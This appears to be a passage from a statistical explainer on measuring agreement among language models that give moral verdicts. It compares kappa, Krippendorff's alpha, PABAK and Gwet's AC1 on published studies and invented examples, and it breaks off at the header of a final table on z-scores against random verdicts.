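MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of research in the field, reports alphas between models ranging from −0.64 to 0.34 in the study of Reddit dilemmas. The −0.64 cannot be an alpha for the whole panel, because with seven models that alpha could not be lower than about −0.17.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen computed a separate alpha for each pair of raters, with the official Reddit verdicts as an eighth rater, and displayed the results in a grid. The −0.64 is the alpha between Claude Haiku and Mistral, and the 0.34 is the alpha between GPT-4 and the Reddit verdicts.

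The seven models form 21 pairs, 14 of which have a negative alpha. Eleven of those 14 include Mistral or Llama 2, and the other three include Gemma and have alphas close to zero. The average alpha is −0.13 across all 21 pairs, but 0.14 across the ten that exclude Mistral and Llama 2.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe a negative alpha as systematic disagreement, and they attribute the low values for Mistral and Llama 2 to those models' unusual patterns of verdicts. Claude Haiku blamed the other party in 86.9 percent of posts and Mistral in 7.6 percent, while Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79.2 percent. Like Fleiss' kappa, alpha uses pooled verdicts, so differences in how often models give each verdict lower it even if their verdicts on individual posts are unrelated. For the invented models that answered "permissible" 90 and 10 percent of the time, alpha was −0.64 even though their verdicts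 were unrelated.

Cohen's kappa would give a much less extreme value for Claude Haiku and Mistral. The two models rarely favour the same verdict, so if each answered at random but kept its own verdict rates, they would match on at most 9 percent of posts. Even if they had never agreed, kappa could not be lower than about −0.10.

The forum's five verdicts have no natural order, so nominal distance is the obvious choice for calculating alpha, but the published values seem to use a different distance. With nominal distance and the published shares, the lowest possible alpha for Claude Haiku and Mistral is about −0.45, which would mean they never agreed. The published value is −0.64, and the −0.62 for PaLM 2 Bison and Mistral is also below this limit. Perhaps the calculation treated the five verdicts as points on a scale. If so, the values depend partly on the order in which the verdicts were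 numbered, and the negative ones in particular deserve some caution.

When a model refused to answer, Sachdeva and van Nuenen either repeated the request or recorded the answer as "too little information". They could instead have left the answer blank, which alpha allows. The choice hardly matters here because the models refused fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, but recording refusals as moral verdicts could distort the results for models that refuse often.

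The posts date from October 2022 to March 2023, and all seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the grid is best read as a historical record of how far these early models diverged.

### Recovering chance agreement from published figures

Many papers print raw agreement and kappa side by side without printing chance agreement. Rearranging the common formula recovers it:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

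*Moral Safety in LLMs* reports that, for 98 percent of dilemmas, two annotators agreed on what would be best for the person described. Their kappa was 0.96, which implies chance agreement of 1 − 0.02/0.04 = 0.50, as expected when two answers are about equally common.

The same calculation can show how verdicts split overall when only two are possible. In Madur's study of five models, alpha was 0.78 with reasoning off, and the published counts imply pairwise agreement of about 0.90. Chance agreement was therefore about 0.56. This is the sum of the squares of the two verdicts' shares, so the shares were roughly 67 and 33 percent.

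The method is most useful for checking whether two kappas in the same paper are comparable. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* provides a good test. Machidon and colleagues took 100 items from each of the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark:

- whether an action is morally wrong
- whether an excuse is reasonable
- whether an expectation is reasonable
- which of two options is better for overall welfare
- whether someone shows a given character trait

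Three people from a pool of five annotated each item, and the majority answer served as the human label. The researchers compared this label with the answers of the three frontier models named in the previous section and of four smaller open models. They also measured agreement among the human annotators and among the frontier models.

| Comparison | Observed agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
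|---|---|---|---|
| Best-matching frontier model and human majority | 0.889 | 0.857 | 0.22 |
| Best-matching open model and human majority | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.23 |
| Human annotators with one another | 0.881 | 0.755 | 0.51 |
| Frontier models with one another | 0.912 | 0.815 | 0.52 |

The paper does not report chance agreement, so the last column is calculated from its rounded figures. Raw agreement between a frontier model and the human majority (0.889) is nearly the same as raw agreement among people (0.881), but kappa is much higher for the first comparison (0.857 against 0.755). Almost all of that difference comes from the very different levels of chance agreement in the two comparisons.

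A chance level of 0.22 is too low for questions with two answers. Chance agreement falls below 0.50 only when the two raters favour different answers. If they match on 88.9 percent of items, their rates for any one answer can differ by at most 11.1 percentage points, which keeps chance agreement above 0.49.

The calculation probably pooled labels from different parts of the benchmark, so that "morally wrong" and "option A" counted as alternatives even though no item offers both. For instance, if three of the five parts shared one pair of labels and the other two each had their own pair, evenly divided answers would give a chance level of 2 × 0.3² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.22. Whatever the exact coding was, this kind of pooling understates how often random answers to the actual questions would match, which inflates kappa.

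Using the chance level of 0.51 from the comparison between people, the best model's kappa would be (0.889 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.77, almost the same as the human value of 0.755. This too is calculated from the published figures and is not a result in the paper.

Even then, the two figures measure slightly different things, because the models were compared with a majority and the annotators with one another. Matching a majority is easier, since the vote removes some individual quirks. If all three annotators answered every item, their pairwise agreement of 0.881 implies that they were unanimous on about 82 percent of items and each matched the majority on about 94 percent. This is higher than the best model's 89 percent, but the comparison favours the annotators because each one's own vote helps decide the majority.

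A single figure for all 500 items can also hide large differences between the five parts. Gemma 12B, one of the open models, matched the human majority on 78.5 percent of items overall, but on only 50.5 percent of the welfare comparisons, about the rate expected from a coin toss. On the other four parts it matched on 81 to 91 percent. Reporting chance agreement and kappa separately for each part would show these differences and avoid the problem of pooled labels. Machidon and colleagues asked for reasons as well as verdicts and found that models and people often gave different reasons for the same answer.

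### Where the word "substantial" comes from

Papers often describe a coefficient with words such as "fair" or "substantial". The usual source is a 1977 article by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, whose scale appears in many reference works, including the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude*. On this scale, a kappa of exactly 0 is "poor", one above 0 and up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 is "fair", up to 0.60 is "moderate", up to 0.80 is "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect".

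Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing an example. They did not derive them from a theory or from the consequences of mistaken ratings. Some textbooks keep the boundaries but change the labels, so that a kappa of 0.70 is "good" instead of "substantial".

Authors also apply the labels loosely. *Moral Safety in LLMs* calls kappas of 0.32 and 0.36 "moderate", although both are in the "fair" band. Sachdeva and van Nuenen use "moderate" both for an alpha of 0.31 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and for Mistral's self-consistency of 0.71, which is more than twice as high.

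Even when authors follow the scale exactly, the way they calculate a coefficient can change its label. Agreement in Krippendorff's five-category example is "substantial" with the nominal distance (0.743) and "almost perfect" with the ordinal distance (0.815). The best model in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* drops from "almost perfect" to "substantial" when its kappa uses the same chance level as the human kappa. The overall split of verdicts can also move a coefficient across a boundary between labels while raw agreement stays the same.

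Sampling error is another reason not to rely on the labels. The 1969 article by Fleiss and colleagues gives a formula for how much kappa varies between samples of cases. For their 200 hypothetical cases, the standard error is 0.054, so a 95 percent confidence interval around the kappa of 0.43 runs from about 0.32 ("fair") to 0.53 ("moderate"). Many studies of moral verdicts use only 100 cases, which would widen an interval like this one by about 40 percent.

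## Why kappa falls when most verdicts go one way

Sets A and B have the same mean modal share, unanimity rate and pairwise agreement, but Fleiss' kappa is 0.58 for Set A and 0.05 for Set B. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.59 for Set A and 0.07 for Set B. On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement is "moderate" in Set A and "slight" in Set B.

The gap comes entirely from chance agreement, which depends on how the verdicts overall are split between the possible answers (their prevalence). In Set B, 44 of the 50 verdicts are "permissible". At that rate, two unrelated verdicts match with probability 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79, so the observed agreement of 0.80 is barely above chance.

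| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that are "permissible" | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Observed pairwise agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement (Fleiss) | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Gain over chance | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Largest possible gain | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.59 | 0.07 |

Kappa can even fall when agreement rises. Suppose one of the two dissenters on case 9 of Set B switches to "permissible", turning a 3–2 split into 4–1. Pairwise agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.82. But the share of "permissible" verdicts rises to 0.90, which raises chance agreement to 0.82 as well, so kappa drops to zero.

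### The two paradoxes

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990, for two raters and two categories. The first is that raters can agree often and still have a low kappa if both give the same answer most of the time. The second is that, for the same observed agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters differ in how often they give each answer than when they match.

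Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate both with invented tables of 100 items. Five of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Table | Both "yes" | Only rater A "yes" | Only rater B "yes" | Both "no" | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
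| 3 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.475 | 0.24 |

Tables 1 to 3 show the first paradox. Agreement is the same in Tables 1 and 2, but kappa falls by more than half because both raters in Table 2 nearly always answer "yes". In Table 3 the raters agree on 90 items, but kappa is negative.

Tables 4 and 5 show the second paradox. In Table 4, each rater answers "yes" 60 times. In Table 5, rater A answers "yes" 75 times and rater B only 45, yet Cohen's kappa is higher in Table 5. Fleiss' kappa is 0.17 for both tables, because 60 percent of the pooled answers are "yes" in each. A study that averages Cohen's kappa over pairs of models is therefore exposed to both paradoxes, while one that uses Fleiss' kappa or alpha is mainly exposed to the first.

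A single formula accounts for both. It uses two indices that Byrt and colleagues proposed in 1993. The prevalence index, PI, is the number of items on which both raters answer "yes" minus the number on which both answer "no", divided by the total. The bias index, BI, is the same calculation for the two kinds of disagreement. With P for observed agreement, Cohen's kappa is:

kappa = (2P − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

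For a fixed level of imperfect agreement, kappa falls as the split between the verdicts becomes more lopsided and rises as the raters differ more in how often they give each verdict. In Table 2, PI is 0.75 and BI is 0.05, so kappa is 0.14/0.44 = 0.32. For Fleiss' kappa, the BI terms drop out and PI becomes the difference between the two verdicts' overall shares. That difference is 0.76 in Set B, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.578)/(1 − 0.578) = 0.05.

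Flight and Julious (2015), in *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic*, suggest considering other figures alongside kappa, including the highest kappa that the raters' totals allow. This maximum helps little with the first paradox. For Table 2 it is 0.77, and dividing the kappa of 0.32 by it gives 0.41, still far below the 0.70 of Table 1. For Table 3 the maximum is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing.

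### Coefficients that do not fall

The simplest remedy is to fix chance agreement in advance. Robert Brennan and Dale Prediger proposed in 1981 that it should be 1/q, where q is the number of possible verdicts:

Brennan–Prediger coefficient = (P − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

With two verdicts this becomes 2P − 1, which Byrt and colleagues called the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. It is 0.60 for both Set A and Set B because pairwise agreement is 0.80 in both. PABAK adds no information to raw agreement and only rescales it so that fair coin tosses score 0.

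The Brennan–Prediger coefficient also depends on q, the number of possible verdicts. If the models in Set B could have answered "unsure" but never did, q would be 3 and the coefficient would rise to 0.70, even though every verdict would be the same. Kappa would stay at 0.05, because an answer that no model gives adds nothing to kappa's chance agreement.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1 that defines chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that raters guess on some items and know the answer to the rest, and that only a guess can produce a chance match. Chance agreement is then the probability that at least one of two raters guesses, multiplied by the probability that they match when this happens.

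Gwet sets the second probability at one half, for a guess between two options. The first is unknown, so he estimates it from how evenly the verdicts divide. If p is the overall share of "permissible", his estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the verdicts divide equally and 0 when they are all the same. Multiplying by one half gives:

AC1 = (P − 2p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p(1 − p))

In Set A, chance agreement is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 and AC1 is 0.62. In Set B, chance agreement is only 0.21 and AC1 is 0.75. AC1 rises as verdicts become more lopsided because Gwet treats an even spread of verdicts as a sign of guessing, so AC1 subtracts little chance agreement when a panel nearly always gives the same verdict.

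Lopsided verdicts raise the chance term in Fleiss' kappa but lower it in AC1. With two possible verdicts, the two terms always add up to 1, as 0.79 and 0.21 do for Set B. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, trace the conflict to the fact that kappa compares observed agreement with an expected rate of agreement, while AC1 compares it with an expected rate of disagreement.

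*High Agreement and High Prevalence*, an article on the kappa paradox, gives AC1's chance agreement for more than two verdicts as the sum of p(1 − p) over all verdicts, divided by the number of verdicts minus one. This chance agreement never exceeds 0.5.

### Agreement on each verdict separately

Cicchetti and Feinstein addressed the paradoxes by reporting agreement separately for each category. For a panel, this means comparing each "impermissible" verdict with the other models' verdicts on the same case and counting the matches. Set A has 20 such verdicts, each compared with four others. Of these 80 comparisons, 60 match, so agreement on "impermissible" is 0.75. Set B has six such verdicts, and 4 of the 24 comparisons match, so agreement is 0.17.

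In Set B, if one model calls a case impermissible, another model picked at random will agree only one time in six. If the first model calls the case permissible, the second will agree 89% of the time, compared with 83% in Set A.

Verdict-specific agreement also explains what kappa measures. With two possible verdicts, Fleiss' kappa is exactly:

kappa = (agreement on a verdict − overall share of that verdict) / (1 − overall share of that verdict)

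Either verdict gives the same result. Learning that one model answered "impermissible" raises the probability that another did from 40 to 75 percent in Set A, but only from 12 to 17 percent in Set B. In Set B, one model's "impermissible" verdict therefore barely helps predict another's.

The next table compares both sets with a panel whose models answer "permissible" 88 percent of the time regardless of the case. The panel's figures are long-run values.

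| | Set A | Set B | Unrelated verdicts, 88% "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Brennan–Prediger (PABAK) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| AC1 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Agreement on "permissible" | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on "impermissible" | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

An AC1 of 0.73 for unrelated verdicts is misleading if read on kappa's scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the Landis and Koch labels do not apply to AC1 and that AC1 values cannot be compared with kappa values.

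*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports both coefficients for four pairs of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder, with raw agreement between 88 and 100 percent. The kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and the AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000. The article describes the first pair's agreement as "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. The second pair has a lower kappa than the third but a higher AC1, so AC1 is not simply kappa plus a constant.

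### The dispute over low values

*Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes a growing number of complaints since 2013 about the results from kappa and alpha. Critics mainly object that a panel can get a low coefficient simply because of the cases it was given.

If two raters checking patients for a trait are each right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the trait is present, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82 percent of patients however common the trait is. But by Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.64 if half the patients have the trait, 0.25 if 95 percent do, and 0 if all of them do, even though the raters are equally accurate in each case.

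In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classify 125 participants. They both answer "positive" for 118 and disagree on the other seven. Raw agreement is 0.944, but the two-rater form of Fleiss' kappa is −0.03. Gwet thinks this is plainly wrong, since anyone looking at the table of ratings would expect high reliability.

A defender of kappa would point out that all seven times one of these raters answered "negative", the other answered "positive". The table therefore provides no evidence that "negative" means the same thing to both of them.

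Klaus Krippendorff defends alpha on these grounds in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program. He takes reliability to be the ability to rely on data, and holds that alpha should be 0 when observers cannot distinguish among the items or might as well have drawn their answers at random from the pool.

ATLAS.ti's *Methods For Testing ICA* applies this reasoning to Krippendorff's example, in which two people agree on six of ten items and chance alone would produce 56 percent agreement. Their result is equivalent to coding one item reliably and the other nine arbitrarily. By the same reasoning, Set B's alpha of 0.07 is equivalent to judging fewer than one case in ten reliably, although the panel was unanimous on six.

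Some critics reject the definition itself. *Do not force agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff, accuses him of arbitrarily redefining reliability, which he had once treated as a synonym for agreement. Much of the dispute is indeed about what "reliability" means, because how often two models give the same verdict is a separate question from whether their verdicts respond to the same differences between cases.

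Set B supports both sides, depending on the question. A company replacing one model with another would find that one verdict in five changes on average, the same as in Set A, so kappa's fall from 0.58 to 0.05 would mislead it. But Set B shows almost nothing about whether the five models recognise the same cases as impermissible. If five models each answered "permissible" 88 percent of the time, independently of one another, ten cases would include on average 5.3 unanimous ones, 3.6 with one dissenter and 1.1 with two. Set B has similar counts of six, two and two. In Set A, by contrast, all five models called two cases impermissible, which independent verdicts at Set A's rates would do in only about one case in a hundred.

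Adding two cases to Set B that every model calls impermissible raises pairwise agreement only from 0.80 to 0.83, but kappa jumps to 0.57. Critics of kappa can point out that the models' verdicts on the original ten cases have not changed. Defenders can reply that the models have now jointly identified impermissible cases, which they had not done before.

Krippendorff's later *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* offers a way to reconcile these views. It argues that when answers vary little, the data carry little information about reliability, and it proposes two measures of that information to report alongside alpha. Krippendorff compares them to the power of a statistical test, its ability to detect an effect that exists. By this standard, Set B's low alpha mostly reflects a lack of evidence. The models may well be able to tell cases apart, but so few "impermissible" verdicts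 could hardly show it.

Comparisons of the proposed remedies sometimes assume an answer to this dispute. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic. It is the sum of the squared counts of each kind of match, divided by the sum of the products of the raters' totals for each category. For Table 2 it is 0.82, close to the raw agreement of 0.85, and they count this closeness in its favour. That is an advantage only if raw agreement is the right measure, in which case a paper could report raw agreement itself. Two raters tossing fair coins would have a B-statistic of 0.25, not 0.

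### Chance for models that do not guess

Researchers often set language models to give their most likely answer each time, which removes most of the randomness from their verdicts. Subtracting chance agreement may then seem odd.

To account for chance, kappa and alpha compare the models' verdicts with the same verdicts shuffled so that they lose their connection to the cases. Alpha's expected disagreement, 0.2155, is the average disagreement that would result from shuffling Set B's 50 verdicts among the table's 50 cells many times. For Cohen's kappa, each model's verdicts are shuffled separately, so every model keeps its own rate of answering "permissible". Neither calculation requires any rater to guess, so the comparison makes equal sense for a model that always repeats itself.

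Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters actually guess some of their verdicts. Suppose the models in Set B did. Guesses match half the time, so disagreement of 0.20 implies that at least one model guessed in 40 percent of comparisons. Half of those, 20 percent of the total, matched by luck. Removing these lucky matches leaves 80 percent of the comparisons. Genuine matches make up 60 percent of the original total, so the corrected agreement is 60/80, or 0.75, which is almost exactly Set B's AC1. The same reasoning gives 0.75 for Set A, but its AC1 is only 0.62 because Gwet's shortcut for estimating the amount of guessing works best when one verdict is rare.

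Gwet assumes that a rater who does not guess classifies the item correctly, so two raters who are both certain never disagree. This may be tolerable for a symptom that is either present or absent, but it is hard to accept for moral verdicts. One model may firmly hold that a lie to spare someone's feelings is permissible and another that it isn't, and AC1 would attribute their disagreement to guessing.

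He also assumes that guesses usually divide evenly, though he allows that they may not. A model with no clear view may fall back on a default answer that other models share, such as "no". The resulting matches would make the verdicts more lopsided, so the AC1 calculation would count them as knowledge.

The baseline for chance agreement need not come from the observed table. Guggenmoos-Holzmann considers a clinician who examines the same 100 ultrasound scans twice for a lesion and gets the same result on 88. The clinician found a lesion in 18 scans on one occasion and 20 on the other, which gives chance agreement of 0.69 and a kappa of 0.61. Guggenmoos-Holzmann also sets out the chance table for a rate of one third, which gives chance agreement of 0.56. Kappa would then be 0.73.

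A study of language models could do something similar. If the five models in Set B answered "permissible" on 60 percent of a much broader collection of cases, chance agreement at that rate would be 0.52 and the coefficient 0.58. The researchers would have to defend their choice of collection, but readers would at least know what "chance" meant.

### Human annotators of moral content

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, report PABAK for people who labelled the moral values expressed in texts. The labels follow moral foundations theory, which groups moral concerns under headings such as care, fairness and loyalty. Annotators decided whether a text expressed each concern, so they were not judging what anyone should do.

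| Texts and annotators | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (23 trained annotators) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Reddit comments (6 trained annotators) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| News passages (654 crowd-workers) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

Since PABAK is 2P − 1, the crowd-workers' scores of 0.33 to 0.44 correspond to raw agreement of about 67 to 72 percent. The news passages have a perfect score in the last column because their data set supplies only positive labels, so every passage counts as containing some moral content and nobody could disagree. Skorski and Landowska warn that this combined category is unreliable.

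The PABAK of 0.83 for sanctity on Reddit corresponds to raw agreement of about 92 percent, but much of that may be agreement that sanctity was absent. Skorski and Landowska estimate that the average annotator missed 55 percent of the comments that expressed sanctity and wrongly marked 4 percent of the rest. If all the annotators had these error rates and made their mistakes independently, that level of agreement would imply that sanctity was present in only about 3 percent of comments. A second annotator would then confirm a "sanctity" label only about one time in six. This estimate is rough, but it shows that PABAK can be high even when annotators seldom agree on which comments contain a rare value.

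### A panel of five models on one-sided data

Young and Moody (2026) encountered the first paradox in *Code as a Weapon*, where five language models sorted 6,675 potentially harmful requests from eight collections into requests for working code and requests for knowledge alone. This too is a labelling task, and it involves no moral verdicts. Four of the collections consisted almost entirely of requests for code. The table leaves out one of the other four, which had only ten requests.

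| Collection | Majority label "code" | Observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 320 of 320 | 0.989 | −0.006 |
| RMCBench | 473 of 473 | 0.975 | −0.012 |
| ASTRA | 1,993 of 1,995 | 0.925 | −0.020 |
| RedCode | 160 of 160 | 0.850 | −0.081 |
| CySecBench | 702 of 1,820 | 0.839 | 0.664 |
| Scam2Prompt | 971 of 1,377 | 0.901 | 0.768 |
| harmful_behaviors | 123 of 520 | 0.963 | 0.910 |

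RedCode and CySecBench show the same contrast as Sets B and A, but in real data. The models agreed slightly more often on RedCode, yet kappa is −0.081 for RedCode and 0.664 for CySecBench. Young and Moody conclude that kappa is uninformative for the four one-sided collections, and they report observed agreement as the measure of reliability for those. For the mixed collections, they report kappa with a confidence interval.

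They attribute the negative values partly to numerical instability, which seems doubtful because the 95 percent interval for RedCode is narrow, from −0.099 to −0.064. The panel was unanimous on 100 of RedCode's requests and split 4–1 on the other 60. "Knowledge" made up 7.5 percent of all labels, and every "knowledge" label was a lone dissent, so agreement on that label was zero. The formula for verdict-specific agreement therefore gives (0 − 0.075)/(1 − 0.075) = −0.081, which is the published kappa.

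Observed agreement is also weak evidence here. Models answering independently, each choosing "code" 92.5 percent of the time, would agree on 86 percent of comparisons, slightly more than the 85 percent on RedCode. Better evidence for this panel comes from the mixed collections, where the same five models, with the same instructions, reached kappas of 0.66 to 0.91. The models can evidently tell the two kinds of request apart, an ability that RedCode tested little or not at all.

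## Standardised scores for finding ambiguous cases

Kappa, alpha and the average modal share each reduce a whole table to one number. Finding the cases that divide the panel requires a separate score for each case.

When a set has thousands of cases, too many to compare by eye, researchers need a rule for how much disagreement makes a case worth reading. One candidate is the standardised score, or z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a case is from the set's average.

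### Calculating the score

The researcher first picks a measure of agreement for single cases, such as modal share, and works it out for every case. The z-score then compares each case with the whole set:

z = (value for the case − mean of the set) / standard deviation of the set

The last step is to choose a cut-off and flag every case beyond it.

In Set A, the mean modal share is 0.88 and the standard deviation is 0.16. A 3–2 split scores (0.60 − 0.88)/0.16 = −1.75, a 4–1 split scores −0.50 and a unanimous case scores +0.75. A cut-off of −1.5 therefore flags cases 6 and 7, the two 3–2 splits. In Set B, the same cut-off flags cases 9 and 10, which also score −1.75 because modal share does not depend on which verdict has the majority.

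Some programs divide by nine instead of ten when they calculate the standard deviation of ten cases, which changes −1.75 to −1.66. The choice of agreement measure can matter more. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* scores disagreement on a case as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of raters who say that a policy permits it. The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when raters split evenly. With two possible verdicts, this is pairwise agreement on a different scale, so z-scores lie equally far from zero under both measures and both flag the same cases. Other studies use entropy, which measures how unpredictable a verdict drawn from the panel would be and treats a 4–1 split as closer to a 3–2 split than modal share does.

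| Split in Set A | z from modal share | z from pairwise agreement | z from entropy (sign reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 4–1 | −0.50 | −0.79 | −0.91 |
| 3–2 | −1.75 | −1.58 | −1.498 |

All three measures rank the cases in the same order. But with a cut-off of −1.5, modal share and pairwise agreement flag the two 3–2 splits, while entropy narrowly misses them and flags nothing.

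### Scores that depend on the other cases

A z-score compares a case with the rest of its set, so it cannot show that the whole set is contested. Suppose that Set C, also invented, has six 3–2 splits and four 4–1 splits. The mean modal share is 0.68 and the standard deviation is 0.098. The 3–2 splits score −0.82 and the 4–1 splits score +1.22. A cut-off of −1.5 flags no cases, although every case has at least one dissenting model.

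In a set with little disagreement, however, a single dissent can produce an extreme score. If a panel is unanimous on nine cases and splits 4–1 on the tenth, the tenth case scores −3. In Set A, a 4–1 split scores only −0.50.

One more contested case can remove the flags from all the others. With seven unanimous cases and three 3–2 splits, each split scores −1.53, so a cut-off of −1.5 flags all three. If one of the unanimous cases becomes a fourth 3–2 split, the score of each split rises to −1.22 and none is flagged.

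A z-score cut-off below the mean can flag only a limited share of cases, however much the panel disagrees. Suppose that a fraction f of the cases have z-scores of −k or lower. Z-scores average zero, so the remaining cases must average at least fk/(1 − f). The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is then at least fk²/(1 − f). Z-scores always have a variance of 1, so f cannot be more than 1/(1 + k²). A cut-off of −1.5 can therefore flag at most 31 percent of a set, and a cut-off of −2 at most 20 percent.

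The scale can shift a lot in real data. With reasoning off, a 3–2 split scores −3.07 in Madur's set, compared with −1.75 in Set A, because unanimous cases are more common in Madur's set.

The ambiguity scores in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* are also relative, and can be compared only between policies that the same raters judged on the same cases.

### Few possible values and a long tail

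Five models choosing between two verdicts can produce only three modal shares, so a set has at most three different z-scores. In Set A, every cut-off between −0.50 and −1.75 flags the same two cases. A study that reports a cut-off of −1.28 has therefore chosen to flag either 3–2 splits only or both 3–2 and 4–1 splits, and could report that choice directly.

Common rules for z-scores also assume a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. According to the website Statistics By Jim, about one value in 370 in such a distribution lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, but this rule may not hold for other data. Modal shares are usually far from normally distributed, because most cases are unanimous and have the maximum share of 1, while the contested cases form a tail on one side. Because shares cannot exceed 1, no case in Set A can have a z-score above 0.75.

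Small sets impose another restriction. Statistics By Jim gives the largest possible z-score among n values as (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.85 for ten cases. A cut-off beyond 3 would flag nothing in a set of that size, whatever the verdicts were. (This limit applies when the standard deviation uses division by n − 1. Dividing by n makes the limit exactly 3.)

Formal outlier tests do not solve these problems. *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, describes a test for a single outlier in roughly normal data and recommends other tests if there may be several. A set of moral dilemmas will often have several contested cases, and its modal shares will rarely be close to normally distributed.

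Contested cases also inflate the standard deviation used to score them. StatPoint's *Outlier Identification* (2005), a manual for a statistics program, describes two ways to reduce this effect. One is to leave each case out when calculating the mean and standard deviation for its own score. In Set A, this moves the 3–2 splits from −1.75 to −2.27. The other is to replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the cases from their median. This works well for many kinds of measurement but fails in Set A, where six of the ten cases have a modal share of exactly 1. The median absolute deviation is therefore 0, and the formula divides by it. The same thing happens in Set C, where six cases have a modal share of 0.6, and in Madur's data.

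### Fixed cut-offs

Published studies of moral verdicts rarely, if ever, standardise their cases in this way. Most use an absolute cut-off, such as Kim and Flanigan's seven-of-nine rule, which depends only on the verdicts on the case itself. Madur used a rule that counts a case as disputed if there is any dissent, which would correctly flag all ten cases in Set C.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) uses an absolute cut-off to build a collection of controversial dilemmas. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote dilemmas with two options, and three other model judges gave the probability of choosing each. The researchers kept a dilemma only if the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the judges' probabilities was high enough. This divergence is 0 when all the judges give the same probabilities, so the rule would discard a dilemma on which every judge gave each option 50%, even though many people would call it controversial.

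Anyone who uses an absolute cut-off still has to justify it. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026), which deals with classification in general and not moral cases, flags items whose agreement falls below 0.5. The paper suggests adjusting the cut-off to suit the application's tolerance for ambiguity and the budget for human review, so that a cut-off of 0.7 sends more items to reviewers. This is sensible, but the paper's other reason for choosing 0.5, that it lies in the middle of the band labelled "moderate agreement", is weaker because the paper measures agreement with AC1, whose values do not mean the same thing as kappa's.

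Researchers can also repeat an analysis with several cut-offs. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares the relationship advice of language models with that of people on an online forum. The researchers counted people as largely agreeing on a post when at least 70 percent of the qualifying human comments favoured leaving. They then tried cut-offs from 50 to 90 percent. The gap between human and model advice was 0.17 at the lowest cut-off, 0.30 at 70 percent and 0.34 at 80 and 90 percent. The gap therefore appears whichever cut-off is used, but its size doubles across the range.

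Selecting cases because models disagree on them also affects later measurements of agreement. On Madur's disputed cases, the average number of agreeing model pairs rose from 5.4 out of ten with reasoning off to 6.7 with it on. Agreement rose on ten cases, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. Madur takes this as a sign that reasoning narrows disagreement, with caveats about the statistics. But Madur picked these cases because the models disagreed on them when reasoning was off, and even random changes of verdict would tend to raise agreement on such cases and lower it on unanimous ones.

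The overall figures suggest that this happened. If the 79 unanimous cases had stayed unanimous, alpha for the full set would have risen from 0.78 to about 0.84. It rose only to 0.79, so some of the previously unanimous cases must have split. A test of whether a change in settings reduces disagreement should use all the cases, or contested cases selected using a separate round of answers.

### Comparing a case with random verdicts

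The z-score formula also works with a mean and standard deviation from outside the set. If five models each picked between two verdicts at random with equal probability, the modal share would average 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.12. With these values, a given split gets the same score in every study with five models and two verdicts.

| Split | z in Set A | z in Set C | z in Madur's 100 cases | z against random verdicts |
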